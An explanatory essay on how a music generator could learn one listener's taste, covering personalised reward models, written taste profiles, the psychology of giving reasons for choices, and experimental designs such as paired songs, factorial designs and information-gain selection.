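The comparison with LoRe revealed a mistake that did not show up in earlier accuracy figures. LoRe's public code stored each preferred reply as ordinary text and each rejected reply as a Python list. The rejected replies therefore reached the model with brackets and quotation marks around them, so a model could identify the preferred reply from the punctuation alone.

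When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both replies the same way, LoRe's accuracy on new choices fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model it was meant to improve. Citing private correspondence with LoRe's authors, they report that the published figures came from inconsistent formatting. They also corrected a second error, in which the code used an internal part of the network instead of the reward model's scoring weights.

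The brackets are a spurious feature. They marked every rejected reply in both the training and test data, so testing on new choices couldn't reveal the problem. The eight dimensions also collapsed into one, which encoded the formatting, so it would have been wrong to interpret them as dimensions of human taste.

In the corrected comparison on Community Alignment, LoRe correctly predicted 99.5% of its training choices but only 61% of new ones. Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 72.5% of its training choices and 67% of new ones. LoRe had memorised its training data, which is a particular risk when each person supplies little data.

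### Modelling uncertainty about the listener

A single estimate of w_u looks the same whether it rests on three verdicts or three hundred. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, replace it with a probability distribution. Their method, VRF, works in four steps:

1. A network turns each of the person's past choices into a bell curve over positions in a shared taste space. A clear choice gives a narrow curve and an ambiguous one a wide curve.
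2. The method multiplies the curves together, which gives narrower curves more weight.
3. It compares the result with K shared taste types, each of which is also a distribution, and gives more weight to the closer types.
4. It scores new items with that mixture and moves its prediction towards 50% when the types disagree.

For the second step, suppose one choice puts a listener at 1 on some dimension with a variance of 1, and another puts the listener at 3 with a variance of 0.25. The combined position is 2.6, with a variance of 0.2. For the fourth step, suppose the average predicted gap between two songs is 2. The predicted chance that the listener chooses the first song is 88% if all the types agree, but 78% if the gaps have a variance of 4 across types.

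VRF predicted 61.8% of choices on PRISM, compared with 60.1% for a model that treats everyone alike and 60.0% for LoRe. Its probabilities were also more realistic, with the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies falling from 8.4 percentage points to 2.7. With only one past choice per person, it was 1.9 percentage points more accurate than the next best personalised method.

The largest gain was on another dataset, PersonalLLM, where accuracy rose from 90.4% to 95.3%. But as *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) explains, that dataset's users are simulated by combining existing reward models. Low-rank methods assume that people are mixtures of a few shared scoring rules, and these users were built as mixtures.

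It is hard to say how much of the 1.7-point gain on PRISM came from the personal part, because VRF also trains the shared part differently. VRF measures uncertainty with a combined variance that depends on the number of choices and how clear each one is, but not on whether they agree. Two equally clear choices that put a listener at −3 and 3 give a position of 0, with as much confidence as two choices that both put the listener at 0. A listener who loves fast songs on a run and slow ones at bedtime could therefore get a confident estimate of no preference.

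### Taste profiles in words

Language models offer another way to use general knowledge about people's tastes. Their training text includes a great deal about which kinds of music appeal to the same listeners, so a developer can give a model someone's listening history and have it describe their taste. A song generator can use this written profile directly.

*Textual User Taste* (2026) describes a system of this kind in commercial use. The system summarises what a person plays, follows and hides, and when they listen, in a profile with separate parts for music, podcasts, audiobooks and listening habits. Users can add a note such as "more jazz", which is kept apart from the behavioural data so that the language model can distinguish what a person said from what it has inferred.

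A description in words is easier to read than eight unnamed numbers, but its content depends on which model writes it. In an example from *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* (2025), two language models received the same list of one person's recent listening, which included electronic music, R&B, reggaeton and salsa. One profile described a listener who strongly preferred electronic music, especially nu-disco and British synthpop. The other emphasised Latin America and the Caribbean. The listener rated the first profile 7 and the second 4. Both profiles fit items on the list, but they would lead a generator to make very different songs.

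In *PAG-Agent*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people prefer music made from such a profile. They asked 100 people for ten favourite songs each and for personal details, including age, occupation, cultural background and personality type. A language model used the audio of eight of each person's songs and these details to write a profile of their general taste, preferred styles and instruments, and styles to avoid. A second step turned the profile into instructions for a music generator.

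Fifty of the participants later rated albums from three methods on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave one rating for musicality, which the researchers defined as separate from personal taste, and one for how much they liked the album. They didn't know the music was tailored to them.

| Method | Musicality | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Generic request, no information about the person | 4.30 | 3.68 |
| Songs and details turned directly into a request | 4.42 | 4.12 |
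| Songs and details turned into a profile first | 4.40 | 4.76 |

Preference rose by more than a point while musicality hardly changed, which is good evidence that the albums suited their listeners better and weren't just better music. The second and third methods used the same information, so writing the profile itself made a difference.

It is less clear which information mattered. Mao and colleagues used an automatic score for 25 of the participants. A language model described each person's taste on six dimensions, such as energy and novelty, and described the generated album without being told who it was for. The score measured how well the two descriptions matched. Albums made from favourite songs alone scored 0.60, those made from personal details alone scored 0.61, and those made from both scored 0.74.

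Knowing someone's age, job and personality type may only appear to be as useful as hearing their favourite songs, because the reference description of each person's taste came from those same songs and details. If the language model associates a certain age and occupation with energetic music, that association can shape both the album and the reference, and the two will match whether or not the person likes energetic music. The combined method also scored highest partly because it alone used everything that went into the reference. The score does reflect people's taste to some extent, since it had a correlation of 0.64 with participants' stated preferences, but listeners didn't separately rate the albums made from details alone.

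### One score for everyone

Most music reward models don't identify the listener. In *TuneJury*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 17,500 pairs of clips from four public datasets. The model takes a clip and, optionally, the request that produced it, and outputs a single score. It gave the higher score to the clip people preferred in 71% of new pairs. Its accuracy was about 46% when the two scores were nearly equal and reached 97% when they were far apart.

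The pairs with nearly equal scores may include some that hardly anyone can rank and others that divide listeners sharply. Pooled votes don't distinguish the two kinds. Suppose 60% of listeners always choose the vocal version of a song and 40% always choose the instrumental. A pooled model does best by always predicting the vocal version. It is then right about 60% of choices, but wrong every time for listeners who prefer the instrumental.

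MusicRL's reward model pooled its users' choices in the same way. *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (Herremans and Roy, 2025) lists how to evaluate personal preference among the field's open problems.

Pooling is still a sensible way to learn what listeners have in common. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) analysed votes from Music Arena, a site where people compare generated clips, and found that predicted musicality explained the votes much better than a score for how well each clip matched the request. This is consistent with the PAG-Agent experiment, where preference varied but musicality barely did. Individual tastes largely cancel out across thousands of strangers' votes, leaving broad quality, but albums of similar quality differ mainly in how well they suit the person.

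Maximising a pooled score is also no safer than maximising the scores of other reward models. When Kim and colleagues adjusted one generator's output to raise the TuneJury score, the music matched the requests less well and moved further from a reference collection.

### A person or a stereotype?

Suppose a service tells a listener, "You liked this song for its electronic bass," because people with similar likes usually care about the bass. Does that describe this listener or the group?

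Even a learner that ignores other people's tastes has to divide the credit among a song's features somehow. Surveys show that listeners are more likely to care about some features than others, so dividing the credit equally is not a neutral choice. Shared patterns also carry over to strangers. In Eldagla and colleagues' experiment, the average taste of 140 people predicted the choices of 60 others 2.9 percentage points better than the original reward model did. A borrowed estimate is only a starting point, and if the listener hears songs with and without the bass, their own verdicts will gradually outweigh everyone else's.

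That last argument fails if the features always occur together, as the rhythm and the voice do in the example. The listener's own verdicts then never contradict the division of credit borrowed from other people, and a generator that acts on it may keep producing the same combination. The estimate is wrong for people with unusual tastes, who have the most to gain from personalisation.

There is also direct evidence that similar people are a weak substitute for the person. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, had a language model infer a user's preferences from past choices, write scoring criteria, and score two chatbot replies. They could repeat this several times and average the scores, and could add scores based on the preferences of similar users:

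| Basis for the scores | Accuracy on Chatbot Arena | Accuracy on PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| The user, scored once | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| The user, scored 16 times | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| The user, scored 32 times | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| The user, scored 16 times, and 8 similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| The user, scored 16 times, and 16 similar users | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| 8 similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Using similar users' tastes alone worked much worse than using the user's own history. Adding eight similar users to that history helped, but only about as much as scoring the user another 16 times. Adding 16 similar users instead of eight removed the benefit, perhaps because the extra users were less similar.

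Demographic details helped even less. When the judge was a language model with no special training for the task, accuracy on PRISM was 52.0% with no information about the user, 53.0% with details such as age, religion and location, and 56.2% with the user's past choices.

In the Community Alignment data, Movva and colleagues found that the preference for paragraphs or lists varied with age, gender and education, and that people with different political views reacted differently, on average, to spiritual reflections. But the dataset has so many judgements that even a small difference between groups is statistically significant, and two groups can have different averages even when most of their members have similar tastes. Movva and colleagues recommend personalising low-risk features such as formatting but not political ones, partly to avoid echo chambers.

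One way to test whether a system has learned individual tastes is to swap people's profiles. If a person's own weights predict their choices no better than a randomly chosen person's weights do, the system has learned about people in general. When Eldagla and colleagues ran this test on simulated users with planted tastes, a user's own weights were 40 percentage points more accurate than someone else's. For the real people in PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference was about zero.

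A stricter version would swap profiles between people of the same age, occupation and background. For generated music, a listener could rate one album made from their own profile and another made from the profile of someone matched in this way. If the ratings were the same, the listener's profile would have described only the group, even if they liked both albums. If they rated the album from their own profile higher, we would know that the profile contained something personal, but not which of its claims was correct.

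## Asking the person for a reason

The learner can also ask a listener who has just pressed like for a reason. The strict model from earlier, where a listener either requires a feature or ignores it, shows how much the answer could add. After one liked song with ten features, 1,024 tastes remain. If the listener truthfully says that the driving rhythm mattered, 512 remain, a gain of one bit. If the learner also assumes that the unmentioned features don't matter, only one taste remains, a total gain of ten bits.

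Nine of those ten bits come from assuming that the features the listener left out don't matter. Suppose the listener also requires female vocals and a chorus, but mentioned only the driving rhythm because it stood out. The learner will expect the listener to like every song with a driving rhythm. If half of those songs have female vocals and half have a chorus, independently, the listener will like only a quarter of them.

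A reason can also divide the credit between features that always occur together, which verdicts can't do. This works only if the learner knows which property of the sound the words refer to and the listener is right about what they responded to.

### Learning from what people don't mention

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, built a training method on the assumption that people mention what matters. They showed people pairs of mushrooms and asked which one they preferred overall and which they preferred on each feature, such as colour or size. They also asked people to say in their own words which features were important to the choice.

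The method treats every unmentioned feature as irrelevant to that choice. It creates new comparisons by swapping the two items' values on those features and keeping the person's answer. Suppose a listener prefers a song with a driving rhythm and a male singer to a slow song with a female singer, and mentions only the rhythm. The method adds a comparison in which the driving song has the female singer, the slow song has the male singer, and the listener still prefers the driving song. If two songs differ in six features and the listener mentions one, there are 31 ways to swap the other five, so one choice becomes 32 comparisons.

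The new answers can be wrong if small preferences add up. Suppose the rhythm is worth 1.5 to a listener and five other features are worth 0.4 each. The listener prefers a song with all six features to a song with none, and gives the rhythm as the reason. After the method swaps the other five features between the songs, the first song is worth 1.5 and the second 2.0. The listener would now choose the second song, but the method would record a preference for the first.

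Peng and colleagues first simulated people who answered every question correctly. Each mushroom had six features, and one, three or all six of them affected its value. The full method learned more accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than a model trained on choices alone, and the advantage was largest when few features mattered. In a second test, real people described flight preferences they had been given, such as liking certain airlines and disliking long stops. GPT-4 converted each description into a list of relevant features. The method still beat the model trained on choices alone, although the descriptions were often messy.

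In another experiment, 36 people in three groups of 12 judged mushrooms. The full method again did best. People who answered all three kinds of question didn't take significantly longer than people who only made choices, and weren't significantly more frustrated. But people who answered only the first two kinds did take longer, even though they had less to do than those who answered all three, so with groups this small the results on effort may be partly due to chance.

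A more serious limitation is that the participants weren't expressing their own tastes. The researchers gave them a formula for a mushroom's tastiness and taught them to apply it. The study shows that people can describe a rule they have just read, which is much easier than working out why they liked a song.

### Making the reason explain the choice

Swapping features requires a list of features to swap. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, describe a method called ReCouPLe that works without one. A person compares two recordings of a robot and gives a reason for the choice in ordinary language. The method then works as follows:

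1. A language model converts the reason into a list of numbers, ψ, which defines a direction. A second network, the only part that learns, converts each recording into a list of the same length, φ.
2. The method splits φ into the part that lies along the reason, φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ)ψ, and the remainder, φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.
3. It scores each part against θ, a list of numbers for the task description. This gives r∥ = φ∥·θ and r⊥ = φ⊥·θ, and the recording's total score is their sum.
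4. Training adjusts the network so that r∥ alone predicts the person's choice under the Bradley-Terry model.
5. A penalty of (r⊥(A) − r⊥(B))² holds the remainder neutral, by pushing the two recordings towards equal scores on everything the reason doesn't cover.

A further penalty limits how much of the total score r∥ can supply, so that the remainder doesn't shrink to nothing.

Suppose we apply this to two songs, with ψ = (1, 0) for "driving rhythm" and θ = (1, 1). The network represents song A as (2, 1) and song B as (0, −1), and the listener prefers A because of its rhythm. The total scores are 3 and −1, so the model already predicts the choice, but half of the gap comes from the second number, which might represent the voice. Ordinary training doesn't penalize this, but ReCouPLe adds a penalty of 4, which shrinks only if the network moves the second numbers closer together.

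Hwang and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task. The reason was always that the cube was larger. The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often each model gave the preferred recording the higher score:

| Training | Picking, original colours | Picking, swapped | Placing, original colours | Placing, swapped |
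|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only, one task | 98.0% | 54.0% | 100% | 83.0% |
| Choices only, both tasks | 95.3% | 60.0% | 100% | 82.0% |
| Reasons as an extra prediction target | 94.0% | 62.0% | 100% | 80.0% |
| ReCouPLe | 99.3% | 82.0% | 100% | 94.0% |

The third model received the same reasons as ReCouPLe but hardly benefited from them, so how a model uses a reason matters a great deal. Removing the rule that holds the remainder neutral lowered ReCouPLe's average accuracy on swapped colours from 87.2% to 72.6%.

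People may also not need to give a reason for every choice. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, accuracy on picking with swapped colours was 78.3%. Using 16 different wordings of the reason raised it to 86.7%, and doubling the comparisons to 2,000 per task raised it to 91.3%, compared with 69.3% for the model trained on choices from both tasks.

But a reason alone isn't enough to determine which property of a recording it refers to. If the larger cube is red in every example, a network can fully satisfy the training objective by treating "larger" as meaning "red". Hwang and colleagues trained ReCouPLe only on several tasks at once, and the opposite colours in the picking and placing tasks probably helped it avoid this mistake. For music, "I liked the rhythm" may help little if that rhythm appears with only one kind of voice in the system's examples and the system has no other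 way to tell the two apart.

A single reason also explained every choice in this test, which won't be true of songs. In another experiment, the reasons varied and the background colour was spuriously correlated with which recordings were preferred. After the researchers swapped the backgrounds in one task, a model trained on choices alone was right 23.3% of the time and ReCouPLe was right 71.3% of the time. A more lenient version of ReCouPLe, which lets the remainder differ as long as the reason accounts for more of the gap, reached 79.3%. It had done much worse than the strict version on picking, where one reason was enough.

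In all these experiments, a program wrote the reasons, with access to what had determined each choice. The researchers acknowledge that reasons from real people may be noisy or costly to collect.

### When finer feedback doesn't help

A service could ask about a fixed set of features instead of asking an open question. Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, tested whether this kind of detail improves reward models for generated images. They used about 5,000 images, each rated for satisfaction by nine people. One model learned to predict the average rating directly. Others first predicted up to 12 attributes, such as whether the image was distorted or matched the nouns in the request, and then combined them into an overall score.

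The direct model predicted people's ratings better. It was also cheaper, assuming each extra attribute costs as much to collect as an overall rating. The researchers then had people compare images favoured by the direct model with images favoured by a 12-attribute model. People preferred the direct model's choice 25.6% of the time and the 12-attribute model's 24.9%, and were unsure the rest of the time. So in this test the detailed feedback was no longer much of a disadvantage, but it still gave no advantage.

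Collins and colleagues offer several possible explanations. The attribute scores came from an AI model and may not have matched human judgement. The method of combining them may have been too simple, or the attributes may have been the wrong ones.

They tested the last explanation with an artificial judge whose verdicts depended only on whether an image was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A model trained on those three attributes did better than one trained on the judge's overall verdicts. Adding the other attributes helped little, and a model trained only on the other attributes did far worse. Detailed feedback can therefore help a lot if the questions cover what people care about, although the experiment can't show that wrong attributes caused the failure with real ratings.

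Long questionnaires also take time. In the comparison of images, people spent an average of 53 seconds on the overall question and a total of 186 seconds on eight questions about quality. A listener could probably judge several more songs in the time it takes to fill in such a form for one.

An open question avoids the problem of choosing the attributes, because the listener chooses them. But it works only if the listener knows what made them like the music.

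### Do people know their reasons?

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't know the reasons for their own choices. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

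In another of their studies, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him behave warmly and half coldly. Most of those who saw the warm version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms attractive, while most of the others found them irritating. Students who saw the cold version said these features had made them like him less, but in fact their dislike of him had lowered their opinion of the features. A listener might likewise praise a singer's voice because they enjoyed the song, and a learner that took the praise at face value would wrongly conclude that they enjoyed the song because of the voice.

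Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, call Nisbett and Wilson's article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but say that no research programme had continued its work. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who treat its stocking study as evidence against introspection have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal. The study was also unusual because the stockings had no real differences for participants to report. Nisbett and Wilson said that they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, but that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

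### Reasons for choices people didn't make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested individual explanations more directly in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked the person why they had chosen it.

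People noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 swapped trials, or 13%. They noticed at most 26% of swaps, including those they reported only afterwards. In the other trials, they explained a choice they hadn't made. Some cited details that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others gave reasons that fitted only the original face, such as a smile, so some memory of the real choice could survive the swap.

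The researchers call this choice blindness. They found that explanations of real and swapped choices did not differ in confidence, detail or emotion, so a learner can't assume a reason is accurate just because the listener sounds sure of it. According to the British Psychological Society, Johansson said that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that people had noticed the swap but were afraid to say so. *Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making* reports that the effect has held up in experiments that accounted for attention and engagement, and that researchers have extended the method beyond faces.

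The choice blindness experiment shows that people can give a convincing reason that they didn't have when they chose. It doesn't show that ordinary reasons are usually wrong, because people explaining a swapped choice have been misled about what they chose, unlike a listener who has just heard a song.

### When explaining changes the preference

Asking for reasons may also change the verdict. In Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), 49 students rated brands of strawberry jam. Those who analysed why they felt as they did agreed with experts less than those who only rated the jams. In popular accounts of the experiment, the correlation with the experts' ratings is 0.55 for students who gave no reasons (Neuroscience Marketing, *Paralysis of Analysis*) and 0.11 for those who did (Culture Making, *Thinking Too Much About Strawberry Jam*).

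In a second study, 243 students judged college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' later choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that looking for reasons draws attention to poor criteria, which people then use in later choices, while rating many attributes makes the options seem more alike.

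If asking for a reason can change a listener's verdict on a song, a service should record the verdict first. The question could still affect the next verdict. A listener who has explained a like by praising the lyrics may pay more attention to lyrics in the next song, and the verdict on that song would then appear to confirm the explanation.

The experts' opinion is a questionable standard here, because a listener's taste isn't wrong just because critics disagree with it. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accepted that a change of attitude after thinking about reasons isn't harmful in itself and could even leave the person better informed. But they expected some bad effects, since people often form satisfactory preferences without analysing them. Whether the change is good or bad, it's a problem for a learner if it disappears once the person stops analysing, because the learner will have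 recorded a temporary preference.

### Evidence that people often do know

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between two rental homes or two films, each described by nine attributes. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices and compared them with the reported weights.

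| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and estimated weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, leaving out people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |

These correlations are high. When the researchers described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, the average prediction was 0.44.

People might have worked out their weights by remembering what they chose, without any insight into how they chose it. To test this, the researchers showed other participants all of one person's choices and paid them for accurately reporting that person's weights. The observers' average correlation was 0.17 lower than the choosers' for homes and 0.25 lower for films. The choosers therefore seem to have had some information that wasn't visible in their choices.

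The results are less encouraging for songs because the attributes came with labels and participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose. Someone who likes a song may be responding to a detail of the production that they have never put into words. Accuracy also varied from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people's ratings of how well they understood themselves didn't predict it, so a service can't find its most reliable listeners by asking who is good at introspection.

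The two bodies of evidence are compatible because Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that people were deliberately comparing, while Nisbett and Wilson looked for influences that people wouldn't think to consider. A listener is probably more reliable when saying "I wanted a female singer" than when saying whether a good mood or the previous song affected the verdict.

Even a fairly inaccurate reason can be useful. If listeners' reports about features were as accurate as the reports about films, with a correlation of 0.57, one report would remove about a third of a learner's uncertainty (measured as variance) about a weight. In the earlier Bayesian example, one like for a song with three features removed about 16%. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that a learner should treat a reason as a noisy measurement rather than ignore it or accept it as the answer.

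### Preferences that form in the answering

A stronger objection to asking for reasons is that the listener may not have a preference to report. Someone who has never thought about how a snare drum should sound can't say which kind they like. If the question leads them to form a preference, that preference can't have caused their earlier like.

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that AI assistants should help people form preferences as well as asking about them. They take three categories from economics:

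- **Search features** are ones the person can already answer questions about. For many listeners, the singer's gender would be one.
- **Experience features** need examples. A listener may not know whether they like a warm bass until they hear it.
- **Credence features** need an explanation. A listener who doesn't know what a compressor does can't say how much compression they want.

The researchers asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and asked them about ten of its features. Participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. All of them needed help with at least one feature, and 44% asked for both examples and explanations. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after reading an explanation. The kind of help needed for each feature varied from person to person, and gender was the only feature that everyone treated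 the same way.

The study counted any written preference as a success, but an answer doesn't prove that a stable preference exists. People in the choice-blindness experiment also answered readily. The evidence would be stronger if the same participants gave the same answers a week later, or chose sweaters that matched those answers.

Saracay and colleagues then built a test in which AI assistants recommended clothes, films and books to simulated users who began with only a few preferences. The assistant could ask questions, show examples or give explanations for up to five turns. It then recommended five items, and the user picked one. No assistant led the user to the right item more than 56% of the time in any area. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the user's full preferences from the start, but only 27.6% of the time through conversation. The assistants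 asked many questions and showed examples, but hardly ever explained a technical feature.

Newer models may do better than these, but the more lasting lesson is that questions alone were not enough. When the researchers replaced one model's descriptions of its examples with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%, because the simulated users learned about features they could then ask for.

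However, the test doesn't settle whether preferences exist before someone asks. Each simulated user had a target item from the start, and its properties determined every preference the user could form, so the assistant was helping the user discover fixed preferences. A real listener might form different preferences depending on which examples came first.

This matters less if the goal is to choose the next song, because a preference that a listener forms while answering can still be a good guide to what they will enjoy. But it would be a mistake to treat that preference as an explanation of the last like. A generator that picks the examples will also have some influence on the taste it is meant to learn.

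### Profiles that listeners can correct

A service can also state its own guess and let the listener correct it. Suno's My Taste, introduced in March 2026, uses such a guess in making new songs, and Spotify began letting listeners read and correct their Taste Profiles the same year.

A single correction can separate two features that always occur together, which no number of likes can do. In the earlier example, a driving rhythm always occurred with a female voice, and a learner that relied on other people's tastes credited the rhythm even for a listener who cared only about the voice. If the profile includes "likes driving rhythms", that listener can delete the line, and the learner can move the credit to the voice.

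A line that the listener leaves alone is harder to interpret. They may agree with it, they may not have read it, or they may accept it even though it is wrong, as most people in the choice-blindness experiment accepted a face they had rejected. A learner should therefore give a correction much more weight than the lack of one. It should also store the listener's corrections separately from its own inferences, as the written profiles described earlier do with users' notes, so that later guesses don't overwrite the corrections.

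Corrections work best for search features. Most listeners can say at once whether "prefers female singers" is true of them, but few could judge "prefers a compressed drum sound" by reading it. To get a reliable answer, a service would have to play them the same song with and without the compression.

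## Changing one feature at a time

Playing a song with and without compression is a good test because nothing else about the song changes. If a listener likes one version and dislikes the other, and presses the right button both times, the compression caused the difference.

A pair like this can answer questions that correlations can't. In the earlier example, where every driving song had a female singer, the learner needs only one new song, the same driving track sung by a man. If the listener still likes it, they didn't need the female voice. The new song also adds a combination that latent positivity requires and the generator had never made.

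A pair also controls for features nobody thought to list. A learner that compares all its female-voiced songs with all its male-voiced ones can adjust for a listed feature such as rhythm, but not for an unlisted one such as a warm bass. If both versions in a pair have the same bass, the bass can't explain why the verdicts differ. If the service picks a version at random, the listener's mood can't influence which one gets played.

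The result applies only to that song, though. A listener who likes female voices with driving rhythms and male voices with slow ones would give the opposite answer for a slow song. Two likes also don't prove indifference, since the listener may like one version more than the other. When both versions get a like, it is better to ask which one the listener prefers.

### Searching with hybrids

A learner often has a liked song and a disliked song that differ in many ways. Suppose they differ in vocals, rhythm, bass, structure, key, lead instrument, echo and introduction, and that exactly one of these eight features decides the verdict. A generator can make hybrids that take some features from each song. If the bass is decisive, the search goes like this:

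| Hybrid | Features taken from the disliked song | Verdict | Remaining suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | vocals, rhythm, bass, structure | dislike | vocals, rhythm, bass, structure |
| 2 | vocals, rhythm | like | bass, structure |
| 3 | bass | dislike | bass |

Each verdict halves the number of features that could be responsible, so finding the right one takes three verdicts with eight features and ten with 1,024. Testing the eight features one at a time would take 4.4 verdicts on average and up to seven. In the strict model, changing one feature was the most informative choice because each feature had an even chance of mattering. Here each has a one-in-eight chance, so changing one feature gives 0.54 bits on average, while changing four gives 1 bit.

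One wrong verdict sends the search into the wrong half, and it can't recover. If the listener presses the wrong button 10% of the time, all three verdicts are right only 73% of the time. Playing each hybrid three times and taking the majority verdict raises the success rate to 92%, but this triples the number of verdicts and assumes the errors are independent.

The search can also fail without any noise. Suppose the listener requires both a warm bass and a minor key, and only the liked song has them. The verdicts are the same as in the table, so the search ends at the bass and misses the key. If the generator then makes songs with a warm bass in a major key, the listener will dislike them all.

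The result is worse if either feature alone is enough for a like. Every hybrid in the search then keeps at least one of them, so the listener likes all three. The search ends at the introduction, which does not affect the verdict.

The learner can catch both mistakes by swapping only the suspected feature between the two original songs. If that feature alone is decisive, both verdicts will flip. The listener who needs both features still won't like the disliked song when it is given a warm bass. The listener who needs only one will still like the liked song when its introduction is changed.

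### Four songs instead of eight

When several features may matter, a factorial design can estimate all their effects together. Three features with two options each make eight possible songs. Playing all eight shows the effect of each feature and also any interactions, which are cases where one feature's effect depends on another. If there are no interactions, half of the songs are enough:

| Song | Rhythm | Voice | Structure |
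|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | driving (+1) | female (+1) | verse-chorus (+1) |
| 2 | driving (+1) | male (−1) | no chorus (−1) |
| 3 | slow (−1) | female (+1) | no chorus (−1) |
| 4 | slow (−1) | male (−1) | verse-chorus (+1) |

The effect of rhythm is the average rating of songs 1 and 2 minus the average rating of songs 3 and 4. Each pair has one female and one male singer, and one song with a chorus and one without, so the effects of voice and structure cancel out. Starting from song 1 and changing one feature at a time would also take four songs, but each effect would depend on only two ratings. The half-fraction uses all four ratings for every effect, which halves the variance of the estimates.

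The drawback is that in every row, the number for structure is the product of the numbers for rhythm and voice. The four songs therefore can't separate the effect of structure from an interaction between rhythm and voice. The same is true of the other two features:

| Effect of | Confused with the interaction between |
|---|---|
| Rhythm | voice and structure |
| Voice | rhythm and structure |
| Structure | rhythm and voice |

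A listener might like female voices with driving rhythms and male voices with slow ones, and not care about structure. This listener would like songs 1 and 4 and dislike songs 2 and 3, so the learner would wrongly conclude that only structure matters. The other four songs would reveal the mistake, because the listener would like the two without a chorus.

The savings grow with the number of features. Seven features with two options each allow 128 different songs, but eight songs are enough to estimate all seven effects if there are no interactions.

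### Lessons from conjoint analysis

Market researchers have used such designs for decades to study how people value the features of products. The psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey provided a theoretical basis in *Simultaneous Conjoint Measurement* (1964). They proved that if a person's ranking of combinations meets certain conditions, each option for a feature can be given a number so that adding the numbers reproduces the ranking. One condition is that a person who prefers one option to another must do so whatever the other features are. The listener whose favourite voice depends on the rhythm violates this condition, so a full ranking of the songs would show that the additive model is wrong.

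Paul Green and Vithala Rao brought the idea to marketing in *Conjoint Measurement for Quantifying Judgmental Data* (1971), and the method became known as conjoint analysis. *New Way to Measure Consumers' Judgments* (Green and Wind, 1975) gives the example of a carpet cleaner with 108 possible combinations of package, brand, price, seal of approval and guarantee, of which a consumer had to rank only 18.

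In a 1990 review, Green and Srinivasan reported that models with interactions often predicted choices less well than simple additive ones, because estimating the extra numbers introduced more error than the greater realism removed. This is some reassurance for anyone using the half-fraction, but a singer and a rhythm may interact more than a package and a price.

Johnson and Orme (1996) analysed 21 commercial studies and found that people could make at least 20 choices without their answers becoming less reliable, although brand mattered less and price mattered more in later choices. Songs take longer to judge than product descriptions. Twenty choices between pairs of 30-second clips would take 20 minutes of listening, so a listener may tire after far fewer choices.

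### Choosing the next song

A learner can also choose each song in light of the verdicts so far, by calculating how much information each possible song would provide on average:

Expected gain = h(p̄) − Σ q_i·h(p_i)

Here q_i is the current probability of explanation i, p_i is the chance of a like if that explanation is right, and p̄ is the overall chance of a like, Σ q_i·p_i. The function h(p), from the earlier formula, is the average information in a verdict. The first term measures how uncertain the verdict is. The second measures how uncertain it would remain if the learner knew the listener's taste, so it represents noise.

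Suppose the learner thinks there is an 80% chance that the listener cares only about a driving rhythm and a 20% chance that they care only about a female voice. The listener presses the wrong button 10% of the time. For a driving song with a male singer, the chance of a like is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The expected gain is h(0.74) − h(0.9) = 0.83 − 0.47 = 0.36 bits. The table also includes a song in an unfamiliar style, which the listener has an even chance of liking under either explanation:

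| Next song | Chance of a like | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, female voice | 90% | 0 bits |
| Driving, male voice | 74% | 0.36 bits |
| Slow, female voice | 26% | 0.36 bits |
| Slow, male voice | 10% | 0 bits |
| Unfamiliar style | 50% | 0 bits |

The verdict on the unfamiliar song is the hardest to predict, but it would say nothing about which explanation is right.

The song the listener is most likely to enjoy is uninformative, so to learn anything about rhythm and voice, the service has to play one the listener is more likely to dislike. It can limit that risk by choosing the driving song with a male singer, which is as informative as the slow song with a female singer and which the listener is much more likely to enjoy.

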